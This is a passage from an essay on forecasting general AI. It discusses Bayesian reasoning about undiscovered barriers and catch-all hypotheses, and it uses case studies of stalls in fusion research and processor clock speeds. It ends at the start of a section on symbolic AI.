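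Davidson estimates that extra labour from AI has already made Anthropic's research about twice as fast. This favours Demski, who expected AI to become a substantial help. It doesn't settle the matter, because Benson-Tilsen doubted whether laboratories' present work leads to general AI, not whether they could do it faster. He compared forecasters who extend the trend to someone who sees carriages drawn by one horse, then two, four and eight, and predicts a team that can pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become much more powerful, but engineers had to stop using horses to achieve this.

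Some of the evidence in the debate is now out of date. In 2025 both men agreed that language models did badly on new mathematics, and Demski found that a model asked to prove a new theorem would usually slip in a basic error. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released in November 2026 fits much better with Demski's expectation that models would learn to invent new abstractions as they reasoned. One reader of the debate took poor performance on long practical tasks as the main sign that language models lacked something important, but said that a time horizon of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software work would change his mind. The best models have passed that mark on METR's tasks, though these are tidier than work inside a company. Nobody can check whether developers have hit the unnamed moles.

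### The No Alternatives Argument

Philosophers have worked out when a fruitless search counts as evidence. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) considers scientists who trust a theory partly because nobody has found another that does the same job. Particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. From the 1980s they were confident that experiments would find some version of it because no alternative fitted the data, though they did not trust any particular version. Experimenters found a Higgs particle in 2012. String theorists have defended their theory in the same way, but no experiment has tested it yet.

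The argument depends on an unknown quantity, the number of satisfactory alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. It also allows for the difficulty of the problem, which includes how clever the scientists are and what tools they have. Dawid and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. If scientists knew how many alternatives exist, their failure to find one would tell them nothing more about whether their theory is right.
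2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make a fruitless search more likely, and a harder problem never makes one less likely.
4. More alternatives never make it more likely that the theory scientists already hold is right.
5. For at least two numbers of alternatives that scientists consider possible, the smaller number makes both a fruitless search and a correct theory strictly more likely.

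"Right" here means that the theory agrees with all past and future observations. From these assumptions it follows that failing to find an alternative raises the probability of the theory. Let yᵢ be the probability that there are i alternatives, tᵢ the probability that the theory is right if so, and fᵢ the probability that the search finds nothing, averaged over levels of difficulty. Write T for "the theory is right" and F for "the search found nothing". Then

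P(T and F) − P(T)·P(F) = ½ · Σ yᵢ·yₖ·(tᵢ − tₖ)·(fᵢ − fₖ)

where the sum runs over all pairs i and k. Having fewer alternatives raises both t and f, or leaves them unchanged, so the two brackets never have opposite signs and no term is negative. The fifth assumption guarantees that at least one term is positive. T and F therefore occur together more often than chance would produce, which is what it means for F to support T. The result holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, provided that scientists are not certain of it.

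The support may be tiny, however. Suppose a theory has either no alternatives or three, with equal probability, and its chance of being right is 80% if there are none and 20% if there are three. If scientists would miss all three alternatives 40% of the time, a fruitless search raises the theory's probability from 50% to 63%. If the problem is so hard that they would miss all three 95% of the time, it rises only to 51%. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* makes this objection, arguing that the formal result does not establish what Dawid wants it to because confirmation can be negligible.

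Dawid and colleagues concede that failing to find alternatives to a theory is also evidence that the problem is too hard for present science, and may support that conclusion more strongly than the theory itself. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version of their result without assuming that a problem's difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives. That assumption would be doubtful for general AI, because if a problem has many hidden obstacles, they are probably also hard to recognise.

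### Updating on a barrier that has not appeared

A simpler version is enough for barriers. Let b be the probability, before anyone looks, that there is a barrier on the current path. Let d be the probability that, if there is one, it would have shown itself by now, either by stopping progress or by giving researchers clear evidence of a limit. (Somebody's merely proposing a barrier doesn't count, since critics have proposed dozens.) The search can find nothing in two ways. Either there is a barrier and it has stayed hidden, which has probability b(1 − d), or there is no barrier, which has probability 1 − b. The probability of a barrier after a fruitless search is the share that belongs to the hidden one:

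P(barrier | none found) = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b)

If b is 50%, the result is 17% when d is 0.8, 41% when d is 0.3, and still 50% when d is 0. The table also includes a forecaster who initially thought a barrier unlikely and one who initially thought it very likely.

| Chance that a real barrier would have shown (d) | b = 10% | b = 50% | b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2% | 17% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 41% | 86% |
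| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

The disagreement over whether AI is more like bridges or cattle is mostly about b, the probability of a barrier before any search. If AI is like cattle, a barrier was never very likely, so forecasters can be confident there is none without having searched very well. If AI is like a bridge that nobody has designed, b is close to 90%, and finding nothing in a search with an 80% chance of exposing a barrier lowers the probability only to about 64%.

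For people who start somewhere in the middle, the crux is d, which depends on where barriers appear. Some would show up early. If networks could not learn grammar, researchers would have noticed years ago. Others would appear only at the scale where they matter. In the debate with Demski, both men agreed that a model trained only to imitate human text has a ceiling somewhere around human ability. Researchers can't see that ceiling by studying a model far below it, and the early models improved smoothly towards it. Developers have since raised the ceiling by training on problems with checkable answers, but researchers who looked only at the trend in 2020 could not have seen that there was one.

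For a crude estimate of d, suppose that a barrier, if there is one, is equally likely to lie at any doubling of task length between one minute and a forty-year career. There are about 11 doublings from one minute to a working week, and about 11 more from a working week to a career. Models that complete week-long tasks have therefore passed about half of the places where the barrier could be, so d is about 0.5. That reduces a 50% chance of a barrier to 33%. Another year at one doubling every 3.6 months would reduce it to about 26%.

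The assumption of equal chances is invented, and it probably favors the current path too much. Success is harder to judge on long tasks and feedback takes longer to arrive, so barriers may be concentrated among the longest ones. METR's tasks are also mostly technical, so a barrier to running a hospital would not appear in them at any length. But a barrier might slow progress well before stopping it, and growth in the time horizon has not slowed. This raises d somewhat, though early data cannot show how near a ceiling is.

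Repeating a search helps only if the new search could find what earlier ones missed. Suppose d, the chance of finding a real barrier, is 0.3 for each of four laboratories. If their searches are independent, the chance that all four miss a real barrier is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and finding nothing lowers a 50% probability of a barrier to 19%. If all four use the same methods and would miss the same things, the probability stays at 41%, the same as after one search. The leading laboratories use much the same methods, so the right figure is probably closer to 41%.

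A fruitless search also changes what kind of barrier a forecaster should expect. Suppose that half of all possible barriers are easy to spot, with d at 0.8, and half are hard to spot, with d at 0.1. If the chance of a barrier starts at 50%, a fruitless search lowers it to 35%. But if there is a barrier, the chance that it is hard to spot has risen from 50% to 82%. Forecasters who judge the remaining risk by the obstacles already overcome will tend to underestimate how hard the next one would be to notice.

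The same formula applies to unforeseen advances if b is replaced by a, the initial chance that some undiscovered method would bring general AI much sooner, and d is the chance that researchers would have found the method by now. If a is 30% and d is 0.3, the failure to find it so far lowers the probability only to 23%. For a method that needs a large and expensive trial, d may be lower still. Physicists had studied superconductivity for 75 years before two of them tried the right kind of ceramic. The same reasoning weakens one of Benson-Tilsen's own reasons for expecting general AI to take decades: the known ideas do not seem to him to add up to a general intelligence. He has granted that this may be a failure of his imagination. Failing to see a route, like failing to see a blocker, is weak evidence when people have not looked hard.

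### The catch-all hypothesis

The number d is difficult to justify. To update on evidence, a reasoner needs to know each hypothesis's likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Faulty test strips would make a run of strange results probable, but the hypothesis "something is true that nobody has thought of" does not make any particular result probable or improbable.

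Philosophers call that kind of hypothesis the catch-all. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) traces the idea to Abner Shimony, who in 1970 proposed including it among the hypotheses scientists consider. Someone who gives the listed hypotheses a total probability of 100% gives zero to every theory that anyone will think of later, and under the usual rules for updating probabilities, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. But Shimony thought that scientists should not put a number on the catch-all.

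Its likelihood is undefined because the catch-all contains every possible hypothesis that is not on the list. Some of these would make the evidence certain and others would make it impossible. To average them, a reasoner would need to know how probable each one is, and nobody can weigh hypotheses that nobody has described. The gap affects everything else. Let τ be the probability of the catch-all, x its unknown likelihood, and m the probability that the listed hypotheses together gave to the evidence. After the evidence, the probability of the catch-all is

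τx / (τx + (1 − τ)m)

If τ is 10% and m is 0.5, the answer can be anywhere from 0% (when x is 0) to 18% (when x is 1). The listed hypotheses share the remaining probability, so their probabilities are uncertain too.

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their solution open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*, assuming that a clean kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a dirty one 20%. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and about 3 in 10,000 if it is dirty, so the evidence favours a dirty kitchen by more than three million to one. But because both chances are tiny, she considers a new hypothesis, that the test strips may be contaminated, which would have made five positive results certain. She takes this hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it the same prior probability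 as the others, and finds it 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

The inspector can compare the hypotheses on her list without knowing the probability of the catch-all, because it cancels out of every ratio. Wenmackers and Romeijn let the reasoner ignore the catch-all until a new hypothesis appears, then bring it back as an unknown quantity. The old hypotheses keep their ratios to one another. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that, as a result, the inspector's probabilities hold only on the supposition that the truth is on her list.

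Open-minded Bayesianism would let a forecaster say that the data favour steady growth in the time horizon over a slowdown due to scarce chips. A timeline forecaster cannot easily settle for such comparisons, because a timeline forecast is supposed to give the probability that general AI will arrive by some date, including the cases that nobody has listed. This requires a figure for the catch-all, and the barrier formula provides one only because it assumes a value for 1 − d, the likelihood of "there is a barrier that nobody has described". The value has to come from a judgement about how well people have searched, rather than from a theory of barriers. The judgement still has some basis, because a barrier to AI is a much narrower idea than "some other theory is true". Whatever its cause, a barrier must eventually make progress stall, and researchers can say where progress has not stalled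 yet.

The philosopher John Earman worried that probability reserved for unknown hypotheses would run out, because each new hypothesis takes some of it. A forecaster who reserves 10% for unforeseen barriers and moves half of what remains to each new barrier discovered would have 1.25% left after three discoveries. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the problem by never giving this reserved probability a number, but a forecaster who does give one should be suspicious of this arithmetic, because being surprised three times is a poor reason to expect fewer surprises.

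Open-mindedness can also go too far, because it is always possible to invent a hypothesis that fits existing results. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning guarantees that a reasoner will eventually settle on the true hypothesis if it is on the list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules this may never happen, since new false hypotheses that happen to fit the past could keep drawing the reasoner away. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no credit for old evidence. Under this rule, the food inspector would have to try a strip on something she knew to be clean. Likewise, a critic who names a new barrier just after a disappointing model release should get credit for what the barrier correctly predicts about the next model, and little for explaining the last one.

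### Learning where to expect surprises

Economists and philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for when a person first considers a new possibility. A common proposal, reverse Bayesianism, is that the person should keep the old probabilities in the same ratios, as the food inspector does. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to steady progress, 30% to a slowdown for lack of chips and 10% to a barrier caused by poor feedback on long tasks. If the forecaster then hears of a new barrier and gives it 20%, the older figures shrink to 48%, 24% and 8% under reverse Bayesianism.

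In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson conclude that this rule does not fit every case and defend a more restricted principle, according to a summary of the paper from Stockholm University. The rule could mislead a forecaster if, for example, the new barrier affects only very large training runs. Such a barrier is no threat in the scenario where chips are scarce, since nobody could make such runs. The new 20% should therefore come almost entirely out of steady progress, which leaves 40%, 30% and 10% for the older possibilities. A forecaster who kept the ratios would overestimate the probability of steady progress by 8 percentage points.

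Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates two steps that reverse Bayesianism combines. A person first has to work out how the new possibility changes the set of possibilities they were considering, and only then can they spread their beliefs over it. In the chip example, the forecaster goes wrong by skipping the first step. A new possibility can also change a forecast more drastically. Schipper (2025) shows that someone even slightly unsure of their original probabilities may replace them with a different set on becoming aware of something new. A forecaster undecided between two models of AI progress might switch from one to the other after learning of a new barrier, which could move the published date by years.

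All these rules apply after the surprise, but a forecaster wants a way to allow for it beforehand. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson treat this as a puzzle. People cannot control which possibilities they are unaware of, and each discovery surprises them, yet they seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. For example, a traveller expects more surprises in a foreign city than at home without being able to name any of them.

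Forecasters can use experience to estimate the probability of unforeseen developments, even though nobody can describe them in advance. AI forecasters now have years of experience with software tasks that a person can finish in a week, and they have some idea how often new difficulties arise there and how long they last. They have almost no experience with AI that runs a company for ten years, so they should reserve more probability for unforeseen barriers, and for unforeseen advances, in a forecast that extends that far.

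## Fusion power and processor speed: two stalls outside AI

Forecasters who want to learn from past surprises need to know what actually happened in them. People often cite two stalls outside AI. In the 1950s, physicists expected fusion power within about twenty years and did not get it. In the mid-2000s, computer processors stopped getting faster after decades of steady growth. The same five questions help to sort out both:

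1. What did people forecast, and on what evidence?
2. What stopped progress?
3. Had anyone described the obstacle beforehand?
4. How long did the stall last?
5. What ended it, or let people go around it?

The answer to the third question decides whether an obstacle was unforeseen, so the dates matter.

### The fusion forecasts of the 1950s

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually forms of hydrogen, and releases energy, as in the Sun and the hydrogen bomb. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which in a reactor requires a temperature above 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. Touching a solid wall would ruin the plasma, so most designers try to hold it with magnetic fields.

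In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva, and predicted that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. IAEA (2008), an anniversary booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, prints the passage. He argued that there was "no basic scientific knowledge in our possession" to show that controlled fusion was impossible, and that less than fifteen years had passed since Enrico Fermi's first fission reactor. The first argument is the "no blockers" intuition that Benson-Tilsen criticised in AI, and the second is an analogy with fission, which had gone well.

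According to TIME's *The Atomic Future*, some scientists thought Bhabha was highly optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative. He suggested that particle accelerators, or even shaped charges of TNT, might ignite the fuel without an atomic bomb. He seems to have thought mainly about starting the reaction, whereas physicists spent the following decades trying to keep the fuel hot.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union already had secret fusion programmes. TIME noted that Bhabha was free of the secrecy rules that silenced American experts, but he probably also lacked their results. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission and had access to those results, called fusion a long-range project, barring an early and unforeseen breakthrough.

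### Why the plasma escaped

A charged particle in a magnetic field spirals along a field line and moves across the field only when it collides with another particle. If the field lines close into a ring, the plasma should leak out very slowly. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001) describes the reactor that Andrei Sakharov calculated on this basis in 1951. Its plasma formed a ring with a cross-section 2 metres in radius, in a field of 5 tesla and at a temperature of about a billion degrees.

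A rough estimate shows why this looked promising. Each collision moves a nucleus about a centimetre sideways, in a random direction, so it needs about 200² = 40,000 collisions to wander 2 metres, or 200 steps. At a billion degrees a nucleus has a significant collision only about twice a second, so heat would take on the order of an hour to escape.

Most researchers first tried a simpler method, the pinch. A strong electric current through a plasma creates a magnetic field that squeezes and heats the plasma. In theory the temperature rises with the square of the current. In July 1952 a Soviet group detected neutrons, a product of fusion, coming from a pinch. This caused excitement, which collapsed after Lev Artsimovich, who led the programme, demanded thorough checks. The pinch was unstable, and its temperature did not keep rising with the current.

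A pinched column of plasma is unstable. If it bends slightly, the magnetic field lines crowd together on the inside of the bend and push it out further. If it narrows at one point, the field there gets stronger and squeezes it more. Early pinches broke up within microseconds. American and British groups had discovered this instability by about 1952, and in 1954 the physicists Martin Kruskal and Martin Schwarzschild published the theory in an ordinary scientific journal without presenting it as fusion research. Anyone could therefore have read about the obstacle a year before Bhabha's speech, but only people inside the secret programmes knew how much trouble it was causing.

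Even when physicists suppressed the worst instabilities, heat escaped far too fast. David Bohm had worked out a formula for this kind of leakage during wartime research on separating uranium, and it appeared in print in 1949. It gives the rate at which plasma spreads across a magnetic field as

D = T / (16B)

where D is in square metres per second, T is the temperature in electronvolts (one electronvolt is about 11,600 degrees) and B is the field in tesla. For Sakharov's reactor, T is 100,000 and B is 5, so D is 1,250. Heat would then escape from a plasma 2 metres in radius in about half a thousandth of a second rather than an hour. Bohm's formula also reverses the effect of heating. Hotter particles collide less often, so under the older theory a hotter plasma should leak more slowly, but under Bohm's formula it leaks faster.

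It is harder to say whether anyone foresaw this obstacle. The formula existed six years before Bhabha's forecast, but it summarised measurements from a different kind of device, and nobody had shown that it would apply to a fusion machine until researchers built some. At Princeton, Lyman Spitzer had invented the stellarator, which holds plasma in a ring using only external magnets. Impurities and contact with the walls could have explained why the first stellarators leaked, so Princeton built a larger one, Model C, to reduce both. Experiments from 1961 to 1966 still found Bohm's rate of loss. The physicist Dale Meade called the early 1960s "the depths of despair" for this line of research.

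Theory could not easily have replaced the experiments. According to Physics Today (1969), two basic numbers describe the behaviour of an ordinary fluid, but an ordinary plasma needs seven or more. If each number can be small, medium or large, a fluid has 3² = 9 regimes and a plasma with seven numbers has 3⁷ = 2,187, and the behaviour can be quite different in each. Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who attended the second Geneva conference, recalls in the IAEA booklet that researchers in 1958 weren't really aware of how much basic plasma physics they still had to learn.

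### ZETA

In August 1957 the British laboratory at Harwell switched on ZETA, then the largest fusion machine in the world. ZETA, a ring-shaped pinch with extra magnets to stabilise the plasma, soon produced large numbers of neutrons. ITER's *Sixty years ago* describes the press conference the following January, where Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, began cautiously by saying that nobody had definitely proved that the neutrons came from fusion in a hot gas. Reporters pressed him until he said he was "90 percent certain". Brian Austin records that *Nature* congratulated everyone concerned on the "successful control of the thermonuclear reaction".

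A few months later Harwell withdrew the claim. TIME reported that Harwell's research director, Basil Schonland, had announced that the neutrons apparently came from fast-moving atoms striking slow ones. Instabilities had accelerated a small number of nuclei, and the rest of the plasma was much cooler than the measurements had suggested. A reactor can't work this way, because accelerating a few nuclei takes far more energy than their collisions release.

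Scientists at Harwell had heard about this false signal before ZETA existed. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, gave a lecture there explaining why the neutrons from Soviet experiments did not come from true fusion. Cockcroft was in America and missed it. An American physicist, Stirling Colgate, had reached the same conclusion about the neutrons from American pinches.

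The Harwell team had reasons to think that ZETA was different. Its plasma lasted for thousandths of a second, about a thousand times longer than in earlier pinches. The temperature they inferred from its light, a few million degrees, would account for the number of neutrons they detected to within a factor of two. American experts who visited thought fusion was the likely source of the neutrons. Forecasters can make the same mistake by accepting too readily that a new system has overcome a known obstacle.

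By the second Geneva conference, in September 1958, forecasts were more cautious. Peter Thonemann, who led Harwell's fusion research, expected it to take ten years to learn whether fusion could generate electricity and ten more to learn whether it was economical. Edward Teller, who had led work on the American hydrogen bomb, thought fusion would have no practical importance before the end of the century, because radiation would damage the reactor's materials and make the energy costly. He also expected surprises that nobody could yet foresee: "we are not even clever enough, I believe, to recognise the surprise". Teller was right that fusion would have no practical importance that century, mostly because he had allowed for engineering problems that the others were not yet thinking about.

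Hintz says that journalists would not accept "we don't know" as an answer, so fusion scientists spoke of "20 years or more". He thinks it may have been a mistake to give any number when nobody knew which way of confining the plasma was best.

### The tokamak

In 1950, at the start of the stall, Sakharov and Igor Tamm had already proposed the method that ended it. Their idea was to combine a strong magnetic field around the ring with a current through the plasma, so that the field lines twist like the stripes on a barber's pole. Their Soviet colleagues built the first such machine in 1955 and later named the design the tokamak. At first, hot plasma boiled material off the ceramic walls, and the temperature stayed between 10 and 30 electronvolts, about a thousandth of what a reactor needs.

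After the 1958 conference, Kurchatov urged the head of the tokamak group to stop building its next machine, T-3, and switch to Spitzer's stellarator. Vitaly Shafranov and a colleague compared the two designs and argued for the tokamak, which Shafranov writes helped tokamak research survive. At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, the Soviet team reported that T-3 had reached nearly 1,000 electronvolts, or more than 10 million degrees, and held its heat far better than Bohm's formula predicted. Many Western physicists did not believe it. Artsimovich invited a British team to bring five tons of laser equipment to Moscow and measure the temperature independently, using a technique that British researchers had developed on ZETA. The team confirmed the result in 1969, and Princeton converted Model C into a tokamak within six months.

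The stall lasted about 13 years, from the first poor tokamak to T-3, or about 16 counting from the failed Soviet pinch. It ended partly because one group had kept working on an unfashionable approach. If Kurchatov had got his way, it might have lasted much longer. Nobody had forecast the jump in performance either, so forecasters in 1967 would have been too pessimistic about the next few years of plasma physics.

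A later setback comes closest to being an obstacle that nobody had described. In the 1970s several countries designed very large tokamaks based on results from smaller ones. When researchers added powerful external heating to medium-sized machines in the early 1980s, confinement worsened as the heating increased, and projections for power plants became much gloomier. In 1982 researchers on the German tokamak ASDEX unexpectedly found that under some conditions the plasma switched abruptly into a state that held its heat much better. This discovery removed much of the setback's effect within a year or two of its appearance.

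Shafranov and colleagues say that Bhabha's forecast was right "in a certain sense", since by 1975 the tokamak had shown that a magnetic field could hold a hot plasma. That seems generous. The European machine JET produced about 2 megawatts of fusion power in 1991 and 16 megawatts in 1997, but heating the plasma took more power than the fusion produced. Only one machine has produced net fusion energy, as Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*. That machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, crushes fuel pellets with lasers instead of holding plasma in a magnetic field. In December 2022, a pellet that received 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules, though the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid.

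The largest tokamak, ITER, is still under construction in France. Its builders have installed seven of the main vessel's nine sections and plan to install the other two by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). Its managers plan to start running it on full reactor fuel in 2039. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems hopes to do so much sooner with a smaller tokamak, SPARC. Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, quotes the company's chief executive as saying SPARC is about 80% complete, and reports that experts remain divided over when fusion could become commercial. Another company, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise*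 (2026).

SPARC is possible because of the ceramic superconductors that surprised physicists in 1986. Magnets made from them reach much stronger fields, and the fusion power from a given volume of plasma rises with the fourth power of the field, other things being equal. SPARC's field is about 12 tesla and ITER's about 5.3, so by this scaling SPARC would produce more than 25 times as much power per unit volume. No fusion forecaster of the 1950s could have included these superconductors, which took more than thirty years to become useful.

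Physics was not the only cause of the delay. *Reflections on Fusion's History* argues that outside events, such as the 1973 oil crisis, which brought very large budget increases, drove most of the growth and decline of the American programme over thirty years. In 1987 a congressional study concluded that just judging fusion's promise would take another thirty years and higher budgets (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). Nobody ran a better-funded programme, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from physics and how much from funding. Only the stall before 1968 looks clearly like a barrier, because more money for the same designs would not have fixed the problems that made the machines of that period fail.

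### How smaller transistors made faster processors

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps a second. The leading desktop processors ran at about 0.033 GHz in 1990 and 1.5 GHz in late 2000, growth of about 44% a year.

Much of this growth depended on rules that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. Transistors are tiny switches, and a processor contains millions or billions of them. Dennard's team asked what would happen if engineers shrank every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ (kappa) and cut the voltage by the same factor. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

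P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V the voltage and f the clock speed. The table follows each quantity, first under Dennard's rules and then if engineers shrink the transistor but leave the voltage alone.

| Quantity | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 1/κ |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 1 |
| Clock speed | κ | κ |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 1 |
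| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | κ² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | κ² |

Under Dennard's rules, each generation of chips is faster and holds more transistors without getting hotter. If the voltage can't fall, shrinking transistors by a factor of κ multiplies the heat from each square millimetre by κ². Manufacturers typically shrank transistors by a factor of about 1.4 per generation, which would double the heat each time.

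Industry forecasts around 2000 assumed clock speeds would keep rising quickly. In December 2000 Intel announced a record-breaking experimental transistor and said it would lead within five to ten years to processors running at 10 GHz on less than one volt. The 2001 edition of the industry's shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, projected about 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and nearly 29 GHz for 2016. These forecasts were based on a trend that had held for decades and on Dennard's theory, which explained the trend. AI forecasters also have a trend, but they have no theory as good as Dennard's to explain it.

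### Leakage

The theory had a known gap. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a certain threshold. Below the threshold the current doesn't stop altogether. It falls off exponentially:

leakage ∝ 10^(−V_t / S)

Here V_t is the threshold voltage and S is the reduction in threshold that increases leakage tenfold. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, S can't be less than about 60 thousandths of a volt, because it depends on how much energy heat gives the electrons. In the chips of the early 2000s, S was about 80 to 100 thousandths of a volt.

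Engineers who cut the supply voltage also have to cut the threshold voltage, or the transistor switches too slowly. If leakage rises tenfold for every 90 millivolts cut from the threshold, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 volts multiplies the leakage by about 13. Leakage hardly mattered when thresholds were high and chips held thousands of transistors. With a hundred million transistors and low thresholds, a chip could lose a third or more of its power to leakage.

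Dennard's team had noted in the 1974 paper that leakage below the threshold does not shrink along with everything else, a particular concern for memory chips. By the late 1990s specialists were warning about it in public. In 1999 Shekhar Borkar of Intel estimated that leakage power would grow about fivefold with each generation. In February 2001, two months after the 10 GHz announcement, Intel's Pat Gelsinger told a conference of chip designers that on current trends processors would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor by 2005, and eventually as much as the surface of the Sun. He concluded that the industry couldn't carry on as before.

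The roadmap took account of leakage by printing an entry in red when no manufacturing solution was known, and people in the industry talked of a "red brick wall" a few years ahead. It still published the speeds that would keep the trend going, and many readers took these for predictions. This was more reasonable than it now looks, because experts had repeatedly announced that chipmakers were about to reach a limit, for instance in how fine a pattern they could print with light, and engineers had repeatedly got past it. A forecaster in 2000 who gave weight to every warning would have been wrong many times before being right about leakage.

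In 2004 Intel introduced a new generation of its Pentium 4 that ran hotter than expected. It cancelled the planned successors in May and a 4 GHz version in October. Its processors reached 3.8 GHz that November. By then supply voltages had almost stopped falling, at a little over one volt.

This stall never really ended. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors could briefly reach about 6.2 GHz, a rise of around 2.5% a year. Engineers reduced leakage with new insulating materials from 2007 and upright, fin-shaped transistors from about 2011. These changes let transistors keep shrinking but did not bring back the earlier growth in speed, because the voltage still couldn't fall much below its existing level.

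### Many cores

Chipmakers instead used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. To run the same chip faster, engineers usually have to raise the voltage along with the clock speed, so power rises with roughly the cube of the speed. Running a core at 80% of full speed therefore takes about half the power (0.8³ = 0.51). Two such cores use about the same power as one at full speed and can do 1.6 times the work. In 2005 Intel and AMD began selling desktop chips with two cores, and the number of cores has grown since.

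Extra cores help only with work that can be split up. If a fraction p of a task can be divided among n cores, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a task can be divided among cores, even a million cores can't make it more than ten times faster. The performance of a single core grew by about 50% a year until 2003, then by about half that, and by the mid-2010s by only a few per cent. People whose programs could not be split up therefore lost much of the yearly speedup they had been getting.

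Neural networks consist mostly of multiplications that a computer can do in any order, so the stall in clock speeds mattered very little for them. Nvidia's H100, which many companies bought from 2022 to train AI models, runs at about 2 GHz, roughly half the speed of a 2004 Pentium 4. It has 80 billion transistors, compared with the Pentium 4's 125 million. Part of that 640-fold increase comes from the H100's size, which is about seven times larger, but most of it comes from smaller transistors. The computing power behind the current path to general AI therefore grew almost entirely after clock speeds stalled.

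### Unforeseen obstacles and ignored ones

Specialists had described leakage 30 years before it stopped processor clock speeds from rising, so it was a foreseen barrier. The forecasts that left it out were wrong because forecasters did not make good use of available information, such as Borkar's paper. Reading could not have warned them of the loss of confinement that appeared in tokamaks in the early 1980s, because nobody had described it.

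Outsiders could only partly foresee the obstacles fusion met in the 1950s. Physicists had published the theory of pinch instabilities and Bohm's formula before Bhabha spoke, but no one outside the secret programmes could have known how much these problems would hinder fusion. Soviet researchers were entering what Shafranov calls a period of profound pessimism at about the time Bhabha made his forecast. So even careful forecasters can miss an obstacle that insiders know about, because the insiders can't discuss it publicly.

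Outside forecasters of AI may be in a similar position. The leading laboratories do not publish all their failed training runs, and they have stronger models than the ones they release, so outsiders could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Secrecy can also delay the discovery of problems. Before 1956, British, American and Soviet physicists discovered the same instabilities separately, and they might have found them sooner if they had shared their results more freely.

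Forecasters can guard against ignored obstacles by asking specialists what worries them and giving their answers some weight, but choosing among the answers is hard. In 2000, the list of possible limits on chips included leakage, the cost of factories, the delay in the wires between transistors and the wavelength of light, and most of these did not stop the industry in the following decade. If specialists foresaw most historical stalls, as they did leakage, the probability reserved for unforeseen barriers (the *b* of the earlier mixture) should be smaller than a count of all stalls suggests, and foreseen barriers should get more.

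### A stalled measure and a missed goal

Clock speed stopped rising, but computing power, which was the reason people wanted faster clocks, kept growing. A forecast in 2000 that computers would be a thousand times more powerful within twenty years would have been roughly right for work that could be split across processors, even though the 10 GHz processor never arrived. But anyone using clock speed as a stand-in for computing power would have concluded in 2005 that progress was over.

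Fusion, by contrast, improved rapidly for decades without producing a power plant. Physicists judge a fusion plasma by the product of its density, its temperature and the time it holds its heat. According to the IAEA booklet, this product doubled every 1.8 years after the invention of the tokamak, a pace comparable to that of computer chips. But it started far below what a reactor needs, and a power plant also requires materials that survive the radiation, a supply of fuel and a price that someone will pay. The best results from magnetic machines have also hardly improved since the late 1990s, largely because the next step needed a machine as big as ITER.

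An AI forecaster who relies on METR's time horizon could make either mistake. If it stopped rising, developers might still be making progress on work that METR's tasks do not cover, or might reach general AI by a method poorly suited to those tasks. If it kept doubling every few months, something the tasks leave out, such as judgement, could still delay general AI.

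## Symbolic AI, neural networks and speech recognition: stalls within AI

AI's own stalls bear more directly on today's forecasts than those in fusion or clock speed, because some of the people involved were predicting general AI. Funding and interest fell sharply during two "AI winters", roughly 1974–80 and 1987–2000. The same five questions apply, but the answers are less clear because AI had no single measure of progress.

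### The forecasts for symbolic AI

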